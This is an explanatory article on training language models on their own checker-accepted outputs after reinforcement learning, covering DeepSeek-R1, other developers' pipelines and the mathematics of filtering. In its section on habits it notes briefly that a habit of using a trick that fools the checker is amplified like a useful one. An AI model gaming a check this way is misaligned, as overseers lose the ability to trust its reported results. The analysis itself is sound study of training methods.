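# Training a model on its own correct outputs after reinforcement learning

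## Background: supervised training, reinforcement learning and checked outputs

To train a language model on its own correct outputs, developers sample many answers from it, check each one, discard the failures and use the rest as worked examples for further training. They often do this late in development, with a model that has already been through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model improves by trial and error against a score. The new model learns to imitate the old model's outputs that passed the check. Because the check typically covers little beyond the final answer, the main question about the practice is what else the new model learns from those outputs.

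### Language models and supervised fine-tuning

A language model is a probability distribution over text. For a prompt $x$ it assigns a probability to every possible output $y$, and it builds that probability up token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, write this as a product:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

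Each factor is the probability of the next token given the prompt and the tokens so far. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model produces an output by sampling one token at a time from these probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different outputs. A higher sampling temperature makes the outputs more varied.

Given the prompt "What is 17 × 6?", the model may write in one sample that 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, so the answer is 102. In another, it may miscalculate 7 × 6 as 32 and answer 92. The steps it writes before the answer are called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

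Training begins with a huge body of text, from which the model learns to predict the next token. This produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained specifically to answer questions. In an example from Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is prompted with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and calendar trivia. During training, developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, which they can later sample from or use to resume training.

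Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a base model into something more useful by training it to reproduce example outputs, token by token. It minimises the cross-entropy loss over a dataset $D$ of prompts and outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right]$$

Suppose the example output for the multiplication problem is just "102", which the model's vocabulary splits into the tokens "10" and "2". If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss on this example is 0.69 + 0.22, or about 0.92. If training raises both probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.21, and the probability of the whole output rises from 0.40 to 0.81. This is the same loss as in the initial training on raw text, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2*, except that developers usually count it only on the tokens of the response,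 not the prompt.

The formula has no term for correctness, so the loss is computed the same way for an example that ends in 92 as for one that ends in 102. The loss also weights every token of a reasoning trace equally, so the model is trained on the phrasing of the working as well as the answer.

### Reinforcement learning with a checker

RL needs prompts and a checker, but no example outputs. The checker determines whether an output is correct, and can be a program that compares the final answer with a stored one, a suite of tests for code, another model acting as judge, or a person. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of the same name, describes a simple checker for mathematics. The model had to put its final answer in a set format, and a program awarded 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 if not. DeepSeek placed no constraint on the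 content of the reasoning, and left mathematical proofs out of the RL data because their correctness is hard to determine.

The procedure is a loop in which the developer samples several outputs for a prompt, scores each with the checker, and adjusts the parameters to make the high-scoring outputs more likely. DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each output with others for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from the output's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

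Suppose the model writes 16 outputs for the multiplication problem, the group size DeepSeek used, and 4 of them end in the correct answer, 102. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the 4 correct outputs and lowers it for the tokens in the 12 wrong ones. The loop then repeats with new samples from the updated model. If all 16 outputs had been right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) calls this an implicit filter, because GRPO in effect trains on prompts of intermediate difficulty.

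### Rejection sampling and distillation

A simpler way to use the same 16 outputs is to keep the 4 that the checker accepts, discard the other 12, and run SFT on those 4. Drawing several outputs per prompt and keeping only the accepted ones is called rejection sampling, and the accepted ones are called the kept outputs. Unlike GRPO, which lowers the probability of the rejected outputs, this method never trains the model on them.

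The term "rejection sampling" comes from statistics. When a distribution is too complicated to sample from directly, statisticians draw samples from a simpler one and keep only those that pass a test. Manning's *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, applies this idea to language models. The complicated distribution is that of high-quality outputs, the simpler one is the current model, and a scoring model tests each output. The chapter calls the method one of the most widely used and least documented in this part of model training.

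In distillation, a student model trains on outputs generated by a teacher model. The teacher is often a stronger, unrelated model. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) gives GPT-4 as an example of a teacher in its definition of rejection sampling. In self-distillation, the teacher and student are the same model or were trained from the same base model. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) describes one such method, in which a model trains on its own traces if they reach the correct answer, end properly and pass a length filter.

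Self-distillation is easy to confuse with distillation from a different, stronger model because both can use the same filtering step. A student trained on a stronger model's outputs can acquire abilities it never had. In self-distillation, the teacher could already produce every correct answer in the dataset at least occasionally, so any benefit must come from something other than a more capable teacher.

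### Before, instead of, or after reinforcement learning

Developers use checked outputs at different points in training, and results from one point do not automatically carry over to another.

Checked outputs can serve as a warm-up before RL. DeepSeek first ran RL directly on its base model. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its outputs were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek then collected thousands of prompts, sampled several outputs for each from R1-Zero, and kept those that were correct and readable. It had these rewritten in a more natural style and fine-tuned the base model on them before starting the RL run for DeepSeek-R1. The warm-up data therefore came from a model that had already been through RL, although the model trained on it had not.

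SFT on kept outputs can also replace RL. Chaudhry compared it with GRPO, an RL method, on a synthetic counting task using a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Both methods used the same prompts and checker, and on two of the three prompt sets they also had the same budget of 19,200 samples. Chaudhry tuned the supervised method over 27 runs but used a single borrowed recipe for GRPO. GRPO still scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher on held-out problems. When the supervised method sampled only once from the base model, accuracy barely changed from that model's 67.3%. Three rounds of resampling from the latest model closed about 30% of the gap with GRPO on the one prompt set where Chaudhry tried it. The experiment covers one task and one small model, with three runs per condition, but its design favoured the supervised method, which makes GRPO's lead more persuasive than the experiment's size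 suggests.

That comparison does not show whether training on kept outputs after RL is useful. In that setting the teacher has already been through RL and the dataset records the resulting behaviour, so the supervised step does not have to discover better behaviour itself. A final supervised stage is SFT on outputs kept from such a teacher, even if a short further stage of RL follows, as it did for DeepSeek-R1. Its value depends on how much of the teacher's behaviour the trained model learns and whether all of that behaviour was worth copying.

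### From pseudo-labels to DeepSeek-R1

The idea of letting a model label its own training data is much older than language models. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, trace it back to work on self-training from 1965. According to *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024), Lee (2013) introduced pseudo-labelling to deep learning for images in *Pseudo-Label*. Lee trained a network on a few labelled images of handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones, treating the network's most probable guess for each unlabelled image as its true label. With 600 labelled images, this cut the error rate on test images from 8.57% to 5.03%. There was no checker, so the network trained on confident wrong guesses as well as right ones.

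*STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), added both an answer check and reasoning traces. The researchers prompted GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to write out its reasoning on questions with known answers. They kept the traces that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the cycle, using the improved model to generate the next traces. For questions the model got wrong, they supplied the answer as a hint, asked for a justification, and removed the hint from the training example. On sums of up to five digits, accuracy reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a baseline trained on 10,000 answers without reasoning. Before fine-tuning, the model scored close to zero on all but the shortest sums. Their stated inspiration was expert iteration, an RL technique in which a fast apprentice imitates a slower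 expert and then takes its place.

The term rejection-sampling fine-tuning comes from Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They sampled a hundred solutions per question, where STaR had sampled one, from models fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They dropped every solution with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation, then removed duplicates, meaning solutions with the same list of equations. They trained the base model on the original data plus the remaining solutions, and found that variety matters more than volume. The fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, produced on average 53 correct solutions per question, of which only about 5 were distinct. Adding its own distinct solutions to the training data raised accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%, and adding distinct solutions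 pooled from several models raised it to 49.3%. The 33-billion-parameter model repeated itself more, with fewer than 3 distinct solutions per question, and gained nothing from its own outputs.

In the same month, Gulcehre and colleagues published ReST, which extended the approach to tasks without a single right answer. For machine translation, they scored each output with a learned reward model, a network that estimates how highly people would rate a translation, and kept the outputs above a threshold. They trained on the same batch of samples several times, raising the threshold each time, so the compute used to generate the batch served several rounds of training.

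Singh and colleagues simplified this into ReST-EM later in 2023. They went back to a yes-or-no check and restarted from the base model in every round. They also justified the loop mathematically as a form of expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between reweighting data and refitting a model. Their main new result was that Google's large PaLM 2 models improved more on competition mathematics and programming problems when trained on their own filtered solutions than when trained on solutions written by people, although the gains shrank after a couple of rounds.

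In all of this work on language models, the model that generated the first training outputs was either a base model or one that had just finished supervised training. *DeepSeek-R1* made the alternative of sampling after RL widely known. DeepSeek first trained its model with a large run of RL, then sampled from it and kept about 600,000 correct reasoning traces for supervised training.

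## How the final dataset is built, and the argument for it

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's R1 paper, describes a final supervised stage in unusual detail. Other developers have since built the stage in their own ways, and some use a different method for part of what it does. The argument for this stage rests on four assumptions about what a checker can guarantee and what a student model learns from its teacher.

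### DeepSeek-R1, step by step

To build the dataset, DeepSeek collected a large set of reasoning prompts and sampled several outputs for each from the checkpoint at the end of R1's first full RL run. DeepSeek then had to decide which outputs were correct.

A program checked the outputs that a simple rule could judge, as it had during RL. It compared mathematical answers with the correct ones, ran code against tests, and checked whether the model had picked the right option on multiple-choice science questions. The RL run had used only reasoning problems that suit such rules, and DeepSeek wanted a wider range for the dataset. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose chat model, checked the outputs for some of the added problems. V3 received the question, the reference answer and the output, wrote an analysis, and then judged the output correct or incorrect. Its instructions defined a correct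 output as one that agrees with the reference in both reasoning and conclusion.

When DeepSeek prepared R1's warm-up data, it had to create its own tests for code problems, because the programming contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder do not publish their original test cases. It gathered 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, and had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek then used contestants' correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and chose from the rest those that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions.

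The RL checkpoint's writing was sometimes chaotic, so DeepSeek also removed correct outputs whose traces contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks.

One printed sample shows what a kept output looks like. The problem is to find the only positive integer $n$ for which the minimum of a sum of square roots is an integer. The trace starts with a geometric picture of a staircase, switches to Lagrange multipliers (a standard method for minimising something under a constraint), and reduces the problem to making $n^4 + 289$ a perfect square. The model then writes that this seems too simple and rechecks its steps. It then factorises 289 and reaches $n = 12$, where the minimum is 145. A tidy write-up of the same solution follows. An answer-matching program checks only the 12, but the student trains on the whole output, including the staircase picture and the recheck.

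To the roughly 600,000 reasoning samples from this process, DeepSeek added about 200,000 that have little to do with reasoning and did not come from the RL checkpoint. It reused parts of DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data, covering writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. It also included software-engineering tasks such as program repair and web development. For some of the added prompts, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a chain of thought before answering, and human annotators verified the results.

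| Domain | Samples | Average tokens per sample | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science (STEM) | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% |

The four reasoning domains add up to about 627,000 samples, a little more than DeepSeek's round figure, probably because the table counts the software-engineering tasks under code. General data makes up 22% of the samples but only about 6% of the 4.3 billion tokens, because its outputs are short. Science and logic account for 37,000 of the roughly 80,000 reasoning prompts that DeepSeek lists for RL, but only about 3% of the reasoning samples here.

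DeepSeek then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model the project had started from, on the dataset for two to three passes. A second RL run mixed checkable reasoning problems with general prompts, and reward models scored the responses to the general prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), from the newsletter Interconnects, describes the supervised stage as the point where DeepSeek begins to turn a reasoning specialist back into a general-purpose model.

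Creating the dataset took about 5,000 of the 147,000 GPU hours used for R1-Zero and R1 together. DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on the same samples.

### A stricter filter: Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0

Tencent followed the same outline in July 2026 for a model that takes in images and text and serves as the reasoning component of robots. According to *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), Tencent first used RL to produce a model that reasons well, then used that model to write the dataset. The prompts came from a large pool of questions that had answers but no reasoning, and the RL model wrote four outputs for each question.

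Correctness is a matter of degree for many of these tasks. If the model has to point at an object in an image, for instance, its score depends on the distance between its point $p$ and the reference point $p^\star$:

$$R = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\lVert p - p^\star \rVert}{200}\right)$$

An output passes if its score reaches the threshold Tencent sets for that type of task. If the threshold were 0.8, for example, any point within 40 units of the reference would count as correct.

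Tencent applied two further filters. First, a language model acting as critic scored each trace for logical coherence, repetition and whether its steps were based on what the image showed, and Tencent removed the low-scoring traces. This critic is meant to judge whether a trace makes sense, whereas DeepSeek's extra rules dealt with how it reads. Second, Tencent favoured prompts on which the model's outputs agreed on the final answer, treating agreement as a sign that the model had reached the answer by reasoning rather than luck. This also skews the dataset towards questions the model already answers reliably.

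About one million traces survived. Tencent combined them with the remaining questions that had only direct answers, and used the mixture to fine-tune a fresh copy of the pre-trained checkpoint. It ran this cycle once. It then used RL to train two specialists from the resulting model, one on tasks with graded scores and one on tasks with discrete answers such as multiple choice, and merged their parameters to produce the released model.

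### How other developers vary the recipe

R1 and Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 each had a single teacher at this stage. Many developers now train several teachers, one per field, and combine them afterwards. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, explain that developers often do this when it is hard to improve one model in every ability at once. However, a specialist may get worse outside its own field, so a later stage has to bring the abilities together.

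For *GLM-4.5* (2025), Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained separate experts in reasoning, agent tasks (multi-step work with software tools) and general chat, then fine-tuned the base model on millions of samples kept from the experts' outputs. The Chinese company StepFun did much the same for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), with experts in seven areas, and presents the method as more stable and efficient than combining the abilities directly through RL. DeepSeek had tried a version before R1 came out, in an experiment described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Data from expert checkpoints raised an earlier model's scores in mathematics and programming, and also made its answers much longer.

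Developers disagree about which prompts belong in the dataset. Tencent's agreement filter favours questions on which the teacher is consistent. The GLM-4.5 team instead dropped the half of its prompts that drew the shortest responses, which it considered easy. Scores in mathematics and science rose by 2% to 4% despite the smaller training set, and using four responses per remaining prompt added another 1% to 2%. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) used an RL-trained expert to answer every prompt in an existing supervised dataset again, and removed the items that the expert never answered correctly, treating them as noise or possible labelling errors.

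Methods also differ in how they treat mistakes inside a long output. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on GLM-4.5's successor, keeps faulty segments in the agent outputs but excludes them from the loss, so the model trains on the recovery from an error without training on the error itself.

Some developers repeat the cycle. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes four rounds. After each RL run, the team gave the latest model new and harder prompts, kept the answers that passed the checkers used in RL, and added them to the data for the next supervised model. The GLM-4.5 team repeated the cycle for agent tasks because RL on them is slow. Whenever progress levelled off, the team replaced the original warm-up data with the RL model's responses, trained a better starting model on them and resumed RL from there.

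| Pipeline | Teacher | Filters besides correctness | Model that trains on the kept outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | One RL checkpoint | Mixed languages, long paragraphs, code blocks | Base model |
| *Seed1.5-VL* | Latest RL model, over four rounds | Endless repetition, overthinking | Next supervised release |
| *GLM-4.5* | Experts in three fields | Repetition, truncation, very short outputs, invalid format | Base model |
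| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Experts in seven fields | Mixed languages, overthinking | Checkpoint from before any fine-tuning |
| *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* | One RL checkpoint | Critic's score, agreement between samples | Pre-trained checkpoint |

The filtering matters a good deal. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned GLM-4.6, another model in the GLM series, on agent data that the model had generated itself. Its average score over several benchmarks was 0.421 with rejection sampling and 0.205 without it, and the lower figure was well below its score before fine-tuning.

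On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the outputs and the teacher grades each token, has taken over some of this work. For its latest series, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists, each with supervised fine-tuning and then RL, and merged them into one student by on-policy distillation. DeepSeek reports that this replaced the mixed RL stage of DeepSeek-V3.2, in which a single model trained on several fields together, so V4 is not direct evidence against rejection sampling. Still, the specialists' abilities now reach the final model mainly through grades on the student's own outputs, whereas R1's abilities reached its final model through a stored set of accepted outputs.

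Other teams use both methods. The GLM-5 team used expert RL and rejection sampling to improve its supervised data, ran several RL stages, and finished with on-policy distillation to restore skills that the later stages had weakened. The teachers were the team's final checkpoints from each earlier stage. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes on-policy distillation between supervised fine-tuning and RL. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Alibaba used on-policy distillation to pass abilities from its larger Qwen3 models to smaller ones. The survey finds similar but vaguer descriptions for two other recent models, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2.

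Some developers still train on kept outputs, however, including Tencent and the makers of several other 2026 models. All of this evidence comes from developers who publish their recipes, most of them Chinese, so it covers only part of the industry.

### Why developers restart from the base model

Once the RL model has written the dataset, most of these developers use it to train an earlier checkpoint instead of the RL model itself. This looks wasteful, since RL used most of the computing time in R1's budget.

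In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, Tencent explains why it fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model instead of the one trained with RL. By the end of RL, a model produces a narrow range of outputs, and fine-tuning it further would preserve that narrowness. A fresh copy can learn both to reason at length and to answer directly from the same mixture of data, because it has no strong prior habit of doing either. Tencent offers this as a design rationale, not an experimental result.

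A related reason to fine-tune the base model rather than the RL checkpoint is that the checkpoint may have developed unwanted habits, such as drifting between English and Chinese. Fine-tuning the checkpoint on clean outputs weakens this habit only indirectly, by making the clean style more likely, because the data contains no examples of drifting to train against. The base model has not been through the RL run that let the habit grow, and if the filter has removed outputs that drift, the new model has little chance to learn it from the data.

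When there are several experts, the developer is partly forced to start the final training from the base model they share. A developer who continued from the mathematics expert would start with a model that lacks what the coding expert learned and may have lost some of its general ability.

Developers also want a good starting point for the next RL run. The Seed1.5-VL team observed that stronger supervised models were also stronger after RL, and StepFun reports that its supervised stage leaves less for the later RL to do.

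*MintAct* (2026) continues from an existing supervised model instead of restarting. It trains one RL specialist per domain for an agent that operates phones, computers and websites, and uses a vision-language model to pick out the successful runs. The supervised model, which already covers every domain, then gets one gentle pass over roughly 90,000 examples.

The restart discards the parameters that RL produced, so the RL run can affect the new model only through the text of the dataset.

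### The argument for the stage

A developer with a good RL checkpoint could simply release it. The case for the extra stage is that nobody can go through billions of parameters and strike out the bad ones, but a developer can do something close to that with a dataset. The RL model writes down what it has learned, the checker and the filters remove what is wrong or unpleasant to read, and a new model learns from the remainder. In its strongest form the argument has four premises:

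1. The outputs that the checker accepts are right.
2. A student trained on right outputs learns only what makes them right.
3. Whether the checker accepts an output does not depend on the model's own beliefs.
4. Copying the accepted outputs keeps the gains from RL and harms nothing else.

If all four hold, the new model has the RL model's abilities without its faults, and the developer can repeat the cycle safely.

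"Right" in the first premise must apply to both the reasoning and the answer, because the student trains on both. The usual argument for the premise is that bad reasoning seldom leads to a correct answer. The problem from DeepSeek's supplement has one correct integer, 12, and infinitely many incorrect ones, so a trace with faulty reasoning will almost certainly end in a wrong answer. For code, a developer can choose tests that catch mistakes real programmers have made. When a language model checks the outputs, the developer can instruct it to examine the reasoning too, as DeepSeek did.

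The second premise is that features of correct outputs unrelated to their correctness, such as favourite phrases or needless detours, should average out across the dataset. R1's dataset has nearly 400,000 mathematical samples on many topics. A detour that suits one problem is useless in the next, but valid inference appears in all of them, and the student can use it on new problems. Developers filter out the quirks they have already noticed, such as mixed languages.

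The third premise separates this method from older self-training such as Lee's, which had no checker to catch mistakes the model made with high confidence. Here the reference answers and the tests come from outside the model. If the RL model has learned a false formula, outputs that use it should reach wrong answers, and the checker should reject them. Even when DeepSeek-V3 is the judge, it is given the reference answer and does not have to solve the problem. This independence also makes repeating the process look safe, because each round should remove the model's errors instead of reinforcing them.

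The last premise has two parts. The first is that the student should learn the behaviour faster than the teacher did, because the kept outputs are samples of what RL produced and give the student a target at every token, while a checker in RL typically gives one score for a whole output. The second is that developers can protect against collateral damage by starting from a model that RL has not narrowed, mixing in general data, and usually running more RL afterwards to repair any remaining damage.

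A dataset of 600,000 outputs is bound to contain some bad ones, but scattered errors of different kinds should do little harm. Recurring errors are a much bigger problem for the argument. If the same flaw gets past the checker thousands of times, it becomes as regular a feature of the dataset as sound reasoning, and the training loss favours copying it just as much.

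## What keeping only correct outputs does to a model's behaviour

When the checker repeatedly misses a flaw, a short calculation using only the teacher's probabilities and the checker's verdicts shows how common that flaw will be in the student. The same calculation works for useful habits, such as rechecking a sum, and harmless ones, such as often using a particular phrase.

### The filtering formula

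Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher gives output $y$ to prompt $x$. Adding up these probabilities over every output the checker accepts gives the teacher's pass rate on that prompt, $p(x)$. The developer discards everything else, so the kept outputs follow this distribution:

$$\pi^{+}(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \pi(y \mid x)\,/\,p(x) & \text{if the checker accepts } y \\ 0 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

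Suppose the teacher answers "What is 17 × 6?" in four ways. In 30% of outputs it adds 10 × 6 and 7 × 6, in 15% it adds up six 17s, in 5% it makes two mistakes that cancel out, and in the remaining 50% it gets the answer wrong. The pass rate is 50%, so the filter doubles the share of each accepted kind, to 60%, 30% and 10%. The first method is still twice as common as the second, and the share of outputs with cancelling mistakes has doubled too.

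This holds in general, because $p(x)$ cancels when one accepted output is compared with another:

$$\frac{\pi^{+}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^{+}(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}$$

SFT carries these odds over to the student. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan et al., 2026) shows that the SFT loss equals a constant plus a measure of the distance between the student's distribution and the dataset's, so the loss is lowest when the two match. A perfectly fitted student therefore keeps the teacher's relative odds among accepted outputs, and the filter removes only what the checker can detect. The paper also shows that an idealised RL update with a yes-or-no score preserves the relative odds among correct outputs, because it multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor.

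The formula also implies that filtering can make an accepted output at most $1/p(x)$ times as likely, where $p(x)$ is the teacher's pass rate on prompt $x$. If an RL-trained teacher already passes 95% of the time on a prompt, that factor is about 1.05, so the kept outputs are nearly an unfiltered sample from the teacher.

Real students do not fit perfectly. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves a bound on how much this can change the pass rate. If the student's loss per output exceeds the minimum by $\Delta$, its pass rate on the same prompts differs from the ideal student's by at most $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$. The bound is useful for short answers but not for long reasoning, because $\Delta$ adds up over every token. A typical mathematical sample in DeepSeek-R1's dataset has about 6,000 tokens, so an excess of only 0.001 per token would make $\Delta$ about 6. The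 bound would then exceed 1, which is already the largest possible difference between two pass rates.

### A habit that helps outputs pass

The filter treats individual accepted outputs alike, but it can still change how common a habit is. Say that a share $h$ of the teacher's outputs show some habit, that outputs with the habit pass at rate $a$, and that the others pass at rate $b$. The habit's share of the kept outputs is then:

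$$h' = \frac{h\,a}{h\,a + (1-h)\,b}$$

If a habit appears in 10% of outputs, and those outputs pass 80% of the time against 50% for the rest, then out of 100 outputs, 8 with the habit and 45 without it pass. The habit therefore appears in 8 of the 53 kept outputs, or about 15%. The increase is the same whether the habit is rechecking the arithmetic or using a trick that fools the checker.

A habit that doesn't affect the pass rate is as common in the kept outputs as in all of the teacher's outputs. A habit that lowers the pass rate becomes less common but does not disappear. If outputs with such a habit passed 20% of the time, it would fall from 10% of the teacher's outputs to about 4% of the kept ones. One round of filtering is a weak way to remove a bad habit that sometimes leads to correct answers.

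If the student keeps the habit at its new rate on new prompts, its pass rate on them rises from 53.0% to 54.5%, a relative gain of 2.9%. Russo proves that for a single choice like this, the relative gain equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the pass rates to their mean. Here that is $(0.09/0.53)^2$, or 2.9%. The method therefore improves a model only to the extent that its options differ in how often they succeed. In Russo's example, a model chooses evenly between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One round of filtering raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the available improvement.

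### Repeating the filter

If every choice succeeds equally often, as on prompts that the student has mastered, the gain is zero. A perfectly fitted student gives only accepted outputs on its training prompts, so its pass rate there is 100%, with or without the habit. A second round on those prompts would filter nothing out, so the habit would stay at 15%.

On fresh prompts the student can fail again, so the checker has something to select. If the habit carries over and the pass rates of 80% and 50% still hold, each round multiplies the habit's odds by 1.6:

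| Rounds of filtering | Share of outputs with the habit | Pass rate on fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 53% |
| 1 | 15% | 55% |
| 2 | 22% | 57% |
| 3 | 31% | 59% |
| 5 | 54% | 66% |
| 12 | 97% | 79% |

Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that exact filtering of this kind converges on the best behaviour available in the starting model. It can never produce a choice that the starting model gave zero probability. They also find it slower than other optimisation methods. In this example, the pass rate takes 12 rounds to come within one percentage point of 80%, whereas a method that could pick the better option directly would need one step. Developers run far fewer rounds in practice, for example one for DeepSeek-R1 and four for Seed1.5-VL.

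The table assumes that the pass rates stay constant and that the checker favours the habit in every round. The first assumption is unlikely to hold, because as a model improves at the task, its outputs without the habit will also fail less often. Without selection by the checker, training a model on its own outputs seldom amplifies a habit. *Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports experiments in which repeated cycles of fine-tuning amplified a trait in only 12 of 270 trials in one setting. More often the trait faded towards its original level.

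The formula assumes unlimited samples, and small samples add another bias. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why RL favours correct outputs that were already common, and both apply to filtering. First, an output's gain in probability is proportional to its starting probability, which is why the 30% method above gained 30 points and the 5% one gained 5. Second, rare correct outputs may never be sampled. A correct solution with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 1.6% chance of appearing in 16 samples, and if it doesn't appear, it is left out of the dataset just as a wrong answer would be.

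These accidents do not cancel out over repeated rounds. If a method accounts for 10% of the accepted outputs on a prompt and the developer keeps four, there is a 66% chance that none of the four uses it, which makes the method rarer in the next round's samples. Huang and colleagues prove that, under a condition on how variety depends on the model's parameters, sampling noise reduces the expected variety of its outputs even when every output is accepted. The preserved odds in the formula are therefore the best case for variety.

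### The tilt towards easy problems

The filter also changes the mix of problems the student trains on. If the developer samples $K$ outputs for every prompt, the expected number kept for prompt $x$ is $K\,p(x)$, which is proportional to the pass rate $p(x)$. With 16 samples per prompt, a problem that the teacher solves 90% of the time contributes about 14 examples on average. A problem that it solves 5% of the time contributes 0.8 on average and has a 44% chance of contributing none.

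Keeping only correct outputs can make a habit more common in the dataset even when the habit has no effect on correctness. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a 90% pass rate, and half are hard, with a 10% pass rate. If the teacher uses some phrase in 20% of its outputs on the easy problems and never on the hard ones, the phrase appears in 10% of all outputs but 18% of the kept ones.

Real datasets show this tilt toward easier questions. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, examined MetaMathQA, a popular training set built by rejection sampling from GPT-3.5. On questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, the hardest of the five levels had the most questions in the original training set but supplied only 10.5% of the kept samples. For 51.1% of the questions at that level, the dataset had no new solution. *Aryabhata* (2025), which describes a model for an Indian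 engineering entrance exam, reports 31,470 questions on which four attempts produced no correct output, so the developers could use them only in RL.

A model specialised in mathematics has the same problem. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct almost always solved about 40% of the problems in a large mathematical dataset and almost always failed about 18%. Without a correction, solutions to the problems it almost always solved would dominate the kept outputs, although the model has little left to learn from them.

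The tilt toward easy questions can also grow from round to round. Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, ran five rounds of filtered training on a model that reasons about images. The easiest of five difficulty levels made up 51.1% of the self-generated data they examined, and the hardest was almost absent. Over the rounds, questions the model always answered correctly took up a growing share of the dataset, while the share of those it got right one time in four shrank. The answers also got shorter, most of all on the hardest problems, where average length fell by 56.5% to 136 tokens. Drawing 16 samples per question instead of 4 gave a lead of 3.9 points after the first round, but that lead had disappeared by the fifth.

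### A quota for each prompt

The obvious remedy is to set a target number of correct outputs for each prompt and keep sampling until it is reached. Tong and colleagues tried two versions, one that collected 40 correct outputs for every question and one that collected more for harder questions, up to 192. They compared both with ordinary rejection sampling, using about 590,000 examples in each dataset. Their teacher, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, had already been through RL, so the experiment resembles a final supervised stage.

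| Student model | Ordinary rejection sampling | Equal quota | Larger quota for harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The scores are average percentage accuracy over six mathematical benchmarks. The quotas clearly helped the two weaker general models. DeepSeekMath-7B, the most relevant student here because the teacher was trained from the same base model, gained only about one point. Tong and colleagues suggest that its extensive mathematical training had already covered most of what it could learn from these questions, in which case new questions would help more than a better balance of answers to old ones.

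One correct output per hard question is also too few. Guaranteeing one for every question did little to improve accuracy on MATH. But in small datasets that favoured hard questions, adding one correct output for each easy question raised accuracy on grade-school problems by about 8 points.

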